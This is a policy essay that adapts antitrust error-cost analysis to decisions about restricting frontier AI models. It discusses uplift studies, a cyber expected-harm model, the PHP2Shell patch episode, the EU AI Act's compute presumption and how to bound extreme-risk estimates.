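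*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. In it, 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work through tasks resembling the steps for building a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices solving biology problems on a computer were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it. The studies suggest that models from 2025 helped novices much more with reasoning through biology problems than with hands-on laboratory work. A regulator who looked only at the computer tasks would probably overestimate how many novices could make a weapon.

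The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. So few people in either group finished that the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants also had trouble getting accurate answers from the models on some tasks, such as molecular cloning. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more skilled user might have got more useful help from them. Both studies used models that are now well over a year old.

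Whether a model appears dangerous can depend on what is measured. For Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked people with a little scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The instructions in the AI-assisted plans sometimes reached expert level across the domains, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological one. A regulator who treated expert-level instructions as proof of danger would have flagged domains in which the study did not confirm that the model made a difference.

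### Incidents

Of the four kinds of evidence, only incidents involve real attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. Later that year Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

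Such cases show that misuse is possible, but a regulator who waits for them will act late and see only part of the harm. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024, while Anterola and colleagues use a worldwide estimate of about $500 billion a year. Some of the gap exists because the larger figure includes spending on defence, but much crime also goes unreported. Incident counts therefore bias a regulator towards false acquittals, though they can lead to a false conviction when an attacker used AI for something they could have done just as well without it.

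### The expected-harm model

Anterola and colleagues combine these kinds of evidence in a single calculation. For each type of attack,

expected harm = attacks per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, add up the differences across all types of attack, and multiply the total by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model, where public access through the developer's servers counts as 1. The result is an estimate, in dollars, of pR from the earlier threshold. A regulator can compare it with the expected cost of a restriction, but can't derive a base rate from it.

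Their cyber case concerns a model as capable as Mythos Preview. For ransomware against large firms, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, or $100 billion in total. They then assume that AI adds 10 per cent more attempts, and that these succeed 60 per cent of the time, a rate taken from the cyber range. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. They repeat the calculation for ten types of attack, grouped here by difficulty.

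| Type of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, simple malware, email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks on hardened targets, software suppliers, infrastructure and whole countries | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

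The last step adjusts the total for release.

| Release | Exposure compared with public access | Harm added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's staff only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

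They use $1 billion as a reference point. California's law treats a single incident as catastrophic at that amount of property damage, whereas their figures are yearly totals over many small crimes. To keep the yearly total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access.

### How much of the cyber estimate is assumption

Only two important inputs come from outside evidence: the $500 billion total, which has a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the cyber range result. The paper assumes the rest, including how the $500 billion divides among types of attack, how many attacks AI adds and how far each kind of release reduces exposure. It states this plainly and warns against using the figures for release decisions.

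The assumptions affect the result more than the test does. A model that failed every run on the cyber range would still have an estimated added harm of about $49.9 billion, because most of that harm comes from phishing and other simple crimes that the range doesn't measure. Weak and strong models would therefore both fall above the $1 billion line. Even where the calculation uses the test result, it is unclear how to interpret it. Multiplying the paper's estimates for each phase of an attack on a large firm gives a success rate of 8.4 per cent instead of 60, and using that figure would reduce the second row of the first table from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

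The model leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders. If that help offset half the harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. The model also counts only the new attempts that AI makes possible and keeps the success rate of existing attackers unchanged. If existing ransomware gangs also succeeded 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, the added harm from ransomware against large firms would be $32 billion, not $12 billion.

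The calculation's most awkward choice for a regulator is its comparison with a world that has no AI, because attackers can use other models if one is withdrawn. If an equally capable rival is already on sale, withdrawing the new model might prevent only a small part of the $67.9 billion. The calculation therefore suits a rule for all models at a given level of capability better than a decision about a single model.

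Anterola and colleagues draw a firm conclusion only about public access, for which the figure exceeds $1 billion anywhere in the range for global cybercrime. They also propose a trigger for stronger safeguards that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. The trigger is a completion rate on the cyber range that is distinguishable from zero. To prevent one lucky run from setting it off, they require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success always meets this requirement. One success in ten, for example, gives a lower end of 0.25 per cent. The trigger is still defensible because one success proves that the model can complete the attack, but it reveals little about how often the model would succeed.

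### Why the method stalls in biology

For biological attacks, there is no usable data to put into the same formula. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the yearly number is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often the full sequence of steps succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. A wrong estimate about cybercrime will eventually conflict with breach reports and insurance claims, but no such record exists to correct a wrong estimate about bioweapons.

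Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage. AI has so far helped most with planning, and some planning tests are now too easy to distinguish between models. Obtaining materials, stabilising the agent and spreading it are still mostly physical problems. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of planning correctly and a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the other stages, perfect advice on planning raises the overall chance from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many people would try and how many would die. The multiplication can also understate the danger, because an attacker who fails to get materials one way may get them another way, and laboratory automation is starting to lower the physical barriers.

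Setting a threshold would require a test that covers the whole sequence, still separates strong models from weak ones, and is trusted by outside experts. The paper identifies no such test. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest. Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Experts then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported no confidence intervals, so the apparent trend may be noise. The paper describes what a biological threshold should look like but does not set one.

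### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Developers have had to decide without such a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required the protections if a model had reached a certain level of capability or had not yet been shown to be far enough below it. Because Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the stronger protections, according to its full report. The company reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

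OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5 later that year. It treated the model's reasoning version as having High capability in biology and chemistry, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three models in a new family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

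Evidence of danger and a lack of evidence of safety justify different probabilities of danger. Suppose again that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and that developers can never rule out danger in those five and fail to rule it out in 60 per cent of the harmless ones. Danger then has not been ruled out in 62 models, of which 5, or 8 per cent, are dangerous. In the original example, a model that failed the test had a 32 per cent chance of being dangerous. A restriction is therefore worthwhile after a failed test when R is above 2.1, but after a mere failure to rule out danger only when R is above 11.4.

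Anthropic's decision can make sense at the lower probability because its protections were narrow. The company expected them to block some legitimate requests, but other users could keep using the model. The same evidence would be a much weaker argument for withdrawing the model.

Others can easily lose this distinction when they report the decision. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4 as having crossed Anthropic's threshold, with "precautionary" in brackets. A regulator who counted every such model as dangerous would be treating uncertainty as harm, and would overestimate the base rate of dangerous models.

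### Choosing a base rate without a track record

The record of earlier models is the obvious starting point for estimating how often a new kind of model is dangerous, but a short record provides little evidence. If 30 frontier models had been released and none had led to serious harm, it would still be hard to exclude a base rate as high as 9.5 per cent, because at that rate 30 models would all prove harmless one time in 20. Earlier models were also weaker, so their record may understate what a new one can do. Before April 2026, results on the cyber range would have suggested that no model could finish it.

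The starting probability also depends on which category of models the regulator uses. Models that have completed the cyber range are probably more dangerous, on average, than models above a certain level of compute. A regulator can start from either group, but if it starts from the models that completed the range, it can't count that result again to raise the probability for a particular model.

Where there is little recorded evidence, most of the estimate must come from experts. The 2025 Singapore Consensus recommends structured methods from nuclear safety and aviation, such as the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, compare their reasons and revise. Asking experts about each step of an attack is more useful than asking for one overall probability because it shows where they disagree. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram of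 linked causes in which each probability depends on the ones before it. After a new test result or incident, the regulator changes one part and recalculates the rest.

None of this will produce risk figures for AI like those used in other industries. American aviation guidance, for example, allows a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for AI too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding cases, and would use them mainly to help choose which capabilities should trigger safeguards.

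### Reporting a range

A realistic estimate will therefore be a wide range, and a regulator should show how the decision changes across it. Suppose experts put the base rate between 1 and 20 per cent, and think that a dangerous model is between three and nine times as likely as a harmless one to fail a test. A model that fails then has between a 3 and a 69 per cent chance of being dangerous. Even this range settles the decision for some values of R. If R is above 33, restricting the model is the better choice even on the most optimistic figures, and if R is below 0.44, allowing it is better even on the most pessimistic ones.

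In this example, learning more about the base rate would be more useful than improving the test. Uncertainty about the test moves the break-even value of R only between 2.1 and 6.3 when the base rate is fixed at 5 per cent, while uncertainty about the base rate moves it between 0.44 and 11 when the test is fixed at its better value.

If R falls between the outer limits, the regulator still needs a single estimate of the probability of danger. Expected cost rises in proportion to that probability, so the right estimate is the ordinary average. Someone who finds base rates of 1 and 20 per cent equally believable should use 10.5 per cent, even if 20 per cent seems extreme. Publishing the range alongside the average lets others see how much the decision depends on the pessimists being right.

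## Estimating what each kind of mistake costs

A regulator that has estimated a range for the probability of danger still needs the cost ratio R before it can decide. Antitrust scholars have argued for forty years about which error costs more, mostly over three reasons Easterbrook gave for preferring false acquittals. He was writing about monopolies, so a regulator has to check whether each reason holds for AI.

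### Three reasons to prefer false acquittals

Easterbrook claimed that most cooperation between firms is beneficial, so a court that excuses a practice it doesn't understand will seldom do harm. Economists can often prove that a useful practice could hurt consumers under certain conditions. He called such proofs "existence theorems" and argued that courts cannot rely on them, because looking for the rare harmful case is expensive and deters good conduct.

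He then argued that competition eventually erodes a monopoly because high prices attract rivals, whereas a practice the Supreme Court has condemned usually stays condemned.

He also thought that monopoly usually costs less than the loss of an efficient practice, since it hurts the economy as a whole only through the sales it prevents. Carlton (2023), in *Errors in Antitrust Enforcement Matter More than You Think*, illustrates this with figures from a 1968 article by Oliver Williamson. In the example, a merger raises prices by 5 per cent, and customers buy about 10 per cent less. Society loses little from this, because customers valued the lost purchases at barely more than the old price. If the merger also cuts the firm's costs by 0.25 per cent, the saving covers the loss. The calculation treats the extra money customers pay on the remaining sales as a transfer to the firm, not a loss.

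Williamson's figure assumes that the price initially equalled the cost of production. Carlton recalculated it for a market where prices were already 10 per cent above cost and found that the merger would need a saving of about 1.3 per cent. With prices 50 per cent above cost, it would need about 8 per cent, because each lost sale in such markets was worth more to society than it cost to supply. The same correction makes price-cutting conduct more valuable, so the usual calculation understates the cost of both errors. Easterbrook conceded in a footnote that firms also spend money to win and keep monopolies, which could make the total loss much larger, but he set the point aside because the amount is hard to measure.

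The claim that most conduct is beneficial concerns the base rate, so it belongs in p, the probability of danger. A regulator who also used it to lower R would be counting it twice. Only the arguments about self-correction and the size of the losses affect R.

Manne adds that innovation makes false convictions both more likely and more costly. Courts have little experience with a new practice, so they are more likely to misjudge it, and a ruling against one innovation may discourage others. This argument applies readily to AI, but inexperience can also make a new danger harder to see. A false acquittal can suppress innovation too. Baker's examples are Microsoft, which shut out new internet browsers that threatened Windows, and a newspaper that obstructed a local radio station when radio was new.

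### How long monopolies last

Baker disputes the claim that markets correct themselves quickly. His main evidence is a study by Levenstein and Suslow of 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. The cartels lasted more than eight years on average, with a median of seven. Twenty-eight per cent lasted at least a decade, and 10 per cent lasted 17 years or more. Antitrust enforcement ended 80 per cent of them, so many would probably have lasted longer without it.

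The study covers only cartels that the authorities caught. Cartels that fell apart within months may never have been noticed, so the 80 per cent figure does not measure how often cartels in general collapse by themselves. The study does show that some cartels can survive for many years without competition destroying them.

Dominant firms can be just as durable. Baker points out that companies such as General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox generally kept their positions for decades, though defenders of self-correction often cite them because they eventually lost their hold on a market. High prices attract a new rival only if it expects them to stay high after it arrives, and an established firm can cut them. Some economists once argued that airlines would keep fares low even on routes with little competition, because a rival could easily move its planes there, but two leading supporters of the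 idea later reconsidered.

Manne largely accepts that markets can be slow but replies that courts are slower. In 1911 the Supreme Court banned manufacturers from setting minimum resale prices. Economists had firmly rejected the reasoning behind this by the 1960s, yet the Court did not overturn the ban until 2007. A wrongly tolerated monopoly leaves angry customers and rivals who can complain to another enforcer, whereas a firm that never tried a useful practice for fear of breaking the law has nothing to show a court. Manne also argues that the worst rules may last longest, because a clear and strict ban produces few cases in which a court could reconsider it.

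Which error costs more depends on the yearly cost as well as how long the error lasts. Suppose a cartel costs 10 units a year for eight years and a mistaken rule costs 1 unit a year for 96 years. The totals are 80 and 96, so the rule is worse. Discounting future losses by 3 per cent a year reduces the totals to about 70 and 31, which makes the cartel worse. Manne admits that evidence for Easterbrook's presumption is hard to find, but says that evidence against it is just as scarce.

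### Correcting a mistake about an AI model

Easterbrook argues that competition corrects monopolies, but it does not undo a cyberattack or cure a disease. A rival developer may even spread a dangerous capability further by matching it. If a regulator wrongly allows a model, the developer has to cut off access, if it can, or other people have to limit the damage.

| Harm and type of release | Can the developer stop further use? | Can others limit the damage? |
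|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, model on the developer's servers | Yes | Often, by repairing software and restoring systems, but stolen data stays stolen |
| Cyberattack, published weights | No | As above |
| Biological attack, model on the developer's servers | Yes, but the attacker keeps any advice already given | Partly, through isolation, treatment and vaccines, but deaths are permanent |
| Biological attack, published weights | No | As above |

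Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer. A developer who finds a problem in a hosted model can withdraw it that day, but once the weights are published, the developer can only ask people to stop using the model, and an attacker will ignore that request.

Suppose a model causes 10 units of cyber harm a month. If the developer notices after three months and withdraws it, the total harm is 30 units. If the weights are public and better defences reduce the harm by 5 per cent each month, the total is 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200 units. Faster patching that reduced the harm by 20 per cent a month would lower the total to 50. If someone else were going to publish an equally capable model after six months, keeping the first one private would prevent only about 53 of the 200 units.

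These corrections help much less when most of the harm comes at once. A pathogen can spread before anyone knows that an attack has happened, let alone that a model helped. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and by then more than a million people had died. Withdrawing a model after a biological attack might prevent another attack but would not reduce the harm from the first. R should therefore be higher for biological harm than for most cyber harm, and higher for published weights than for a hosted model.

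The argument about the size of the losses applies only in part to AI. A useful AI model, like an efficient business practice, can save money every time someone uses it, so wrongly restricting one may be expensive. But a dangerous model mostly harms people who never bought it, and the damage can be many times the developer's revenue.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Even for cyber harm, correction can be slow and expensive. About 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, had been in PHP for more than a decade. They could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. The flaws show how well defenders cope once someone finds a way to exploit such a weakness, although AI did not create them.

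The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how long the repair took. A developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other software. The security team made decisions by consensus, and work stalled repeatedly over months. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying problem, and Calif's report showed that attackers could use it to run their own code. Staff worked on the repair full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. They released it on 21 October, ten weeks after those reports and a day after the flaws' identification numbers had begun circulating online.

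*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. The known dates are consistent with this, but attackers still acted before the public had a fix. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first observed attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the public release. Still, by 30 October Whittaker had seen no wave of successful mass hacks. He credited this partly to the project's plan to supply the largest web hosts with fixes before the public release, and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

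The repair was also incomplete. Version 8.1 and older versions get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Another serious flaw became public two days after the October release, and PHP was still preparing an update for it on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That day PHP fixed seven critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

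An estimate based only on successful attacks would miss much of the harm. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes website operators who spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. The security team also has many more reports to check because of AI-assisted research. Between July and mid-October, it confirmed and published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

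Better AI may not make this kind of correction more effective, because attackers get it too. *The Oracle's Gambit* simulated giving each new model to attackers and defenders at the same time. The frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, while defenders' losses hardly changed. Defenders have more steps to complete than attackers, because they must test a repair and then wait for users to install it.

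### What a wrongful restriction costs

Easterbrook measured the benefit of a business practice by how much it improves on the next-best way to achieve the same end. A regulator can value an AI model in the same way. If the regulator wrongly restricts a model but users can switch to one almost as good, they lose only the difference in value. The regulator has to make the same comparison for attackers. It should not assume that criminals can find a substitute more easily than researchers, or the reverse, without evidence that their options differ.

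Some of the lost benefits are in defence. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. Blocking the newer model completely would have left Mozilla to find about 240 flaws in other ways. Limiting access to trusted defenders would have avoided most of that loss, since Mozilla did the work under such an arrangement. The PHP case also supports distinguishing between blocking a model and limiting access to it, because the reports that finally led to a fix came from security companies and an AI developer.

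Restricting one developer's model also reduces the pressure on its rivals to lower prices and improve their products. Carlton's correction matters if AI companies charge well above the cost of running a model. Suppose a task costs $1 to run and sells for $1.50, and a restriction drives away a customer who valued it at exactly $1.50. Society loses 50 cents even though the customer loses nothing. Rules that impose high fixed costs can weaken competition further, because a large company can spread those costs over more customers than a small one.

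When a government restricts domestic developers, foreign ones may gain customers, investment and staff. Much of this is a loss to one country but only a transfer for the world as a whole, so the regulator has to state whose losses it is counting. It has to estimate any loss of military or cyber advantage separately and explain how the restriction would cause it. It also has to avoid double counting. If every customer moved to an equally good foreign model, customers would lose very little even though the foreign developer would gain a great deal.

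Finally, a mistaken restriction may lead other developers to abandon harmless projects, and this chilling effect is the hardest cost to estimate. Developers have a reason to exaggerate if a regulator asks which projects they would drop, so their behavior after earlier restrictions is better evidence.

### Delay and permanent loss

Easterbrook's warning that the benefits of a condemned practice "may be lost for good" applies to lasting bans. A delay usually costs much less. Suppose a harmless model is worth $100 million a month more than the next-best one, and a better model will replace it after a year. Withdrawing it permanently costs $1.2 billion, while releasing it three months late costs $300 million. The delay costs more if it also pushes back the developer's next model by three months because the two projects share staff or revenue.

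Even a temporary restriction can do permanent harm. A patient may die before a treatment arrives, or a small company that depends on the model may go bankrupt. A regulator should list such losses separately because lifting the restriction will not reverse them.

The harm a delay prevents depends on what people do with the extra time. *The Oracle's Gambit* compares that benefit with the cost of the delay. Its unit is the damage an attacker does in a week by exploiting one completely unpatched flaw, and it assumes that each week of withholding a model from the public costs 0.05 units. After a repair comes out, users take about nine weeks to install it everywhere. When defenders had two flaws to fix, the best policy was to give them Mythos Preview 24 weeks before everyone else. The delay cost 1.2 units and reduced defenders' losses by 3.48 units.

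On those figures, a 24-week delay would be worse than immediate release if each week cost more than about 0.145 units, roughly three times the assumed amount. The researchers chose the weekly cost themselves, from a range in which a limited delay was the best policy, so the 24-week figure is a weak basis for an actual deadline. With only one flaw to fix, the typical answer was 12 weeks.

### Unlimited and extreme costs

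R would be infinite if, as some people think, a sufficiently capable AI model could cause human extinction and no finite number can express such a loss. The calculation would then always favour restriction, because no test can prove that a model's chance of being dangerous is exactly zero, and there would be no point in gathering evidence.

Opponents of restriction can also claim an infinite cost by saying that a model might discover the only treatment for a disease that would otherwise kill everyone, or stop a hostile state from gaining permanent control of the world. If a false conviction has an infinite cost and a false acquittal does not, R is zero, and the regulator must allow every model that has any chance of being harmless. If both costs are infinite, R is undefined. Pascal's wager has a similar weakness. Pascal argued that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational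 to believe in God, and critics replied that some other god might punish that belief.

Ruling out infinite costs, as Kaivanto does, solves only part of the problem. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, extinction costs $80 quadrillion. When a wrongful restriction costs $10 billion, R is 8 million, and a one-in-8-million chance of extinction is enough to justify restricting a model. But an opponent could claim that the restriction itself has the same chance of leading to extinction, which would add $10 billion to the expected cost of restricting and make allowing the model the better choice. The decision depends on whether each side's probability is one in 8 million or one in 80 million, and neither side can show which is right.

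### Ways to bound an extreme estimate

A regulator can begin by counting only what the restriction would change. If a three-month delay would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from two in a million to one in a million, its benefit is one millionth of the harm the catastrophe would cause. Likewise, if the delay only postpones a discovery, society loses three months of the discovery's benefits.

The regulator can also ask each side to explain how its extreme outcome would happen, including who would have to do what and why the decision about this model would make a difference. Easterbrook's complaint about existence theorems supports this requirement, because proving that something could happen doesn't show how often it will. But people can't describe a disaster or a benefit that nobody has yet imagined, and with a new technology these may be the largest effects.

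The regulator could also cap its estimate of the cost, for example at the value of all the lives now at risk. People who give weight to future generations will find this cap far too low, and others reject putting a price on lives at all. The regulator can at least calculate the result with and without the cap. If both calculations favour the same decision, it does not need to settle the dispute.

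Some decision-makers prefer to ignore probabilities below a certain floor, say one in 10,000. Any such floor should apply to the combined risk from all the models that a rule would allow, because small risks can add up. If a regulator allows 1,000 models and each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 per cent. Advocates can also get a risk under the floor by splitting it into narrower scenarios.

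A regulator could instead set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe and choose the cheapest policy that meets it, much as aviation authorities do. This avoids stating a dollar value for the catastrophe but still implies one. A regulator who refuses to spend $10 billion to remove a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe is implicitly putting its cost below $10 quadrillion. The method also fails if the risk exceeds the limit whether the model is allowed or restricted.

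Whichever bound the regulator chooses, it can calculate how much allowing the model would have to raise the probability of catastrophe to reverse the decision. Suppose the ordinary costs favour allowing a model by $2 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, an increase of at least one in 5,000 would reverse the decision. Experts can debate whether the risk is that high using evidence on each step of an attack. If the catastrophe would cost $80 quadrillion, the threshold falls to one in 40 million, which no existing evidence could confirm or rule out. In that case, the regulator should say openly that its decision rests on a view about extreme risks, not on measurements of the model.

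### Combining the estimates

When both costs are uncertain, R should be calculated as the ratio of the expected costs, not as the average of the possible ratios. Suppose that a false acquittal is equally likely to cost $5 billion or $50 billion, and that a false conviction is equally likely to cost $1 billion or $5 billion. Assume too that neither cost depends on the other or on whether the model is dangerous. The expected costs are $27.5 billion and $3 billion, so R is about 9.2 and the correct probability threshold is 9.8 per cent. The four possible ratios are 1, 5, 10 and 50, and using their average of 16.5 would wrongly lower the threshold to 5.7 per cent.

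As R rises from 1 to 50, the threshold falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. Anywhere in that range, the regulator should restrict a model with a 60 per cent chance of being dangerous and should not restrict one with a 1 per cent chance. For probabilities between the two thresholds, the regulator should identify which cost estimate most affects the result. Here, learning that a false acquittal would cost $5 billion would raise the threshold from 9.8 to 37.5 per cent, while learning that a false conviction would cost $5 billion would raise it only to about 15 per cent.

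## Choosing between bans, presumptions, case-by-case review and safe harbours

Estimates of p and R can be enough to decide what to do about one model, but legislators have to write rules for models that don't exist yet. They can decide whole categories in advance, leave every case to an official, or do something in between. Antitrust law uses all of these approaches. Which one has the lowest error cost depends mainly on how often the conduct does harm and how well a court can identify the harmful cases.

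### Antitrust's range of rules

The per se rule against price-fixing is the strictest of these options. Suppose that 95 of 100 bare price-fixing agreements are harmful and five are harmless, and that courts would misjudge 10 per cent of each kind. Banning all 100 produces five false convictions. Examining each one produces, on average, 9.5 false acquittals and half a false conviction. The ban avoids 100 trials, and it also has the lower error cost unless allowing a harmful agreement does less than about half as much damage as banning a harmless one.

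This argument weakens when economists discover that a banned practice has benefits. Easterbrook wrote that, in the decade before 1984, the Supreme Court removed territorial limits on dealers from the per se category, and tying "in all but name".

US antitrust law presumes some mergers unlawful instead of banning them outright. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a merger that would have given one bank at least 30 per cent of its local market. The Court held that a merger which produces so large a share, and significantly raises concentration, is unlawful unless evidence clearly shows that it is unlikely to harm competition. The US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results. The presumption applies if a merger raises this index by more than 100 points and either leaves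 it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market. A merger between firms with shares of 20 and 15 per cent would meet the test, since it would raise the index by 600 points and create a firm with 35 per cent.

A court usually has to judge a merger before seeing its effects, and market shares are much easier to measure than future prices. But shares can mislead, so the presumption is rebuttable. In *General Dynamics* (1974), the Court let a merger of coal producers stand because one of them had few uncommitted reserves left, so its past sales overstated its ability to compete.

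The rule of reason suits conduct that is sometimes harmful and sometimes useful, if a court can tell which. It is also the most expensive approach. Easterbrook objected that judges had to consider the history of the business, the purpose of the restraint and its probable effects, with no guidance on how to weigh them. "When everything is relevant, nothing is dispositive," he wrote. Lawyers therefore keep searching for documents, because one more week might save their client millions of dollars.

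A safe harbour protects conduct that is very unlikely to do harm. The European Union, for example, exempts most agreements between suppliers and distributors if neither side has more than 30 per cent of its market. The exemption doesn't cover a short list of serious restrictions, such as fixing the price at which a shop resells a product. Some harmful agreements will be exempt too, but firms can check their market share before they sign, and most will never need to go to court.

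### Easterbrook's five filters

The simple presumptions that Easterbrook wanted to put in front of the rule of reason take the form of five questions, asked in order.

1. *Does the firm have market power?* A firm that loses its customers when it raises prices can't do lasting harm to competition. One tying case went on for more than a decade before the Supreme Court dismissed it because the defendant supplied less than 1 per cent of the nation's credit.
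2. *Could the firm profit by harming consumers?* American television makers accused Japanese rivals of selling below cost for at least 15 years to drive them out. Easterbrook reckoned that the Japanese firms would have needed a cartel lasting at least 30 years to recover their losses, so the accusation made no sense.
3. *Do other firms in the industry do business differently?* If they do, customers who dislike one firm's terms can go elsewhere, and the court should dismiss the case.
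4. *Did output fall?* A harmful practice should reduce sales. If firms have used a practice for five years without losing much of their market share, the court should assume that it benefits consumers.
5. *Who is suing?* Chrysler sued to stop a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota. If the venture had been a scheme to raise car prices, Chrysler would have gained from it, so the lawsuit suggested that the venture would make cars cheaper.

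Between the second and third questions, the court would ask whether the agreement had any potential benefit. If rivals had agreed on a price without combining any operations, the court would condemn the agreement at once.

Easterbrook's sequence of filters depends on his confidence that markets correct themselves. He justified the five-year test by saying that cartels rarely last that long, but the convicted cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's study lasted a median of seven years. Errors also accumulate across the five filters, because any one of them can end a case in the defendant's favour. If each filter wrongly dismissed 10 per cent of the harmful cases that reached it, together they would dismiss 41 per cent. If each also dismissed half of the harmless cases, only 3 per cent of those would go to a full trial. If 50 of 1,000 practices were harmful, the filters would therefore dismiss about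 20 of them and send about 30 harmless ones to trial. That result is acceptable when false acquittals do little harm, but not when R is high.

### The closest AI rules

| Form of rule | Antitrust example | Closest AI rule or proposal | When it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Price-fixing | The EU's list of prohibited AI practices | Almost every case is harmful |
| Rebuttable presumption | Mergers that greatly raise concentration | The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations | An easily measured feature signals danger, with exceptions |
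| Case-by-case review | The rule of reason | Designation of individual models by the European Commission | Cases vary and the evidence can separate them |
| Safe harbour | Agreements between firms with small market shares | Certification that protects a developer from some lawsuits | Almost every case that meets the conditions is harmless |

The EU's prohibitions cover uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, not general-purpose models. A per se ban on frontier models would be hard to justify by analogy with price-fixing, because nobody has shown that almost all such models do serious harm. A legislator who favoured a ban would have to argue instead that R is extremely high. The analogy fits better for a model trained only to write ransomware, which, like a naked cartel, has no benefits to offset the harm.

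### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers (usually the developers) of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life and protect it against cyberattacks. According to the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

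A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider may contest the result in its notification by submitting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the class.

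In its guidelines on these provisions, the European Commission (2025) explains how it will handle such arguments.

- The provider has the burden of producing evidence against the presumption. It should submit actual or forecast test results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools.
- The main argument open to a provider is that its model is not among the most advanced, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models.
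- Safeguards do not count. A provider can't escape classification by promising that the model will refuse dangerous requests.
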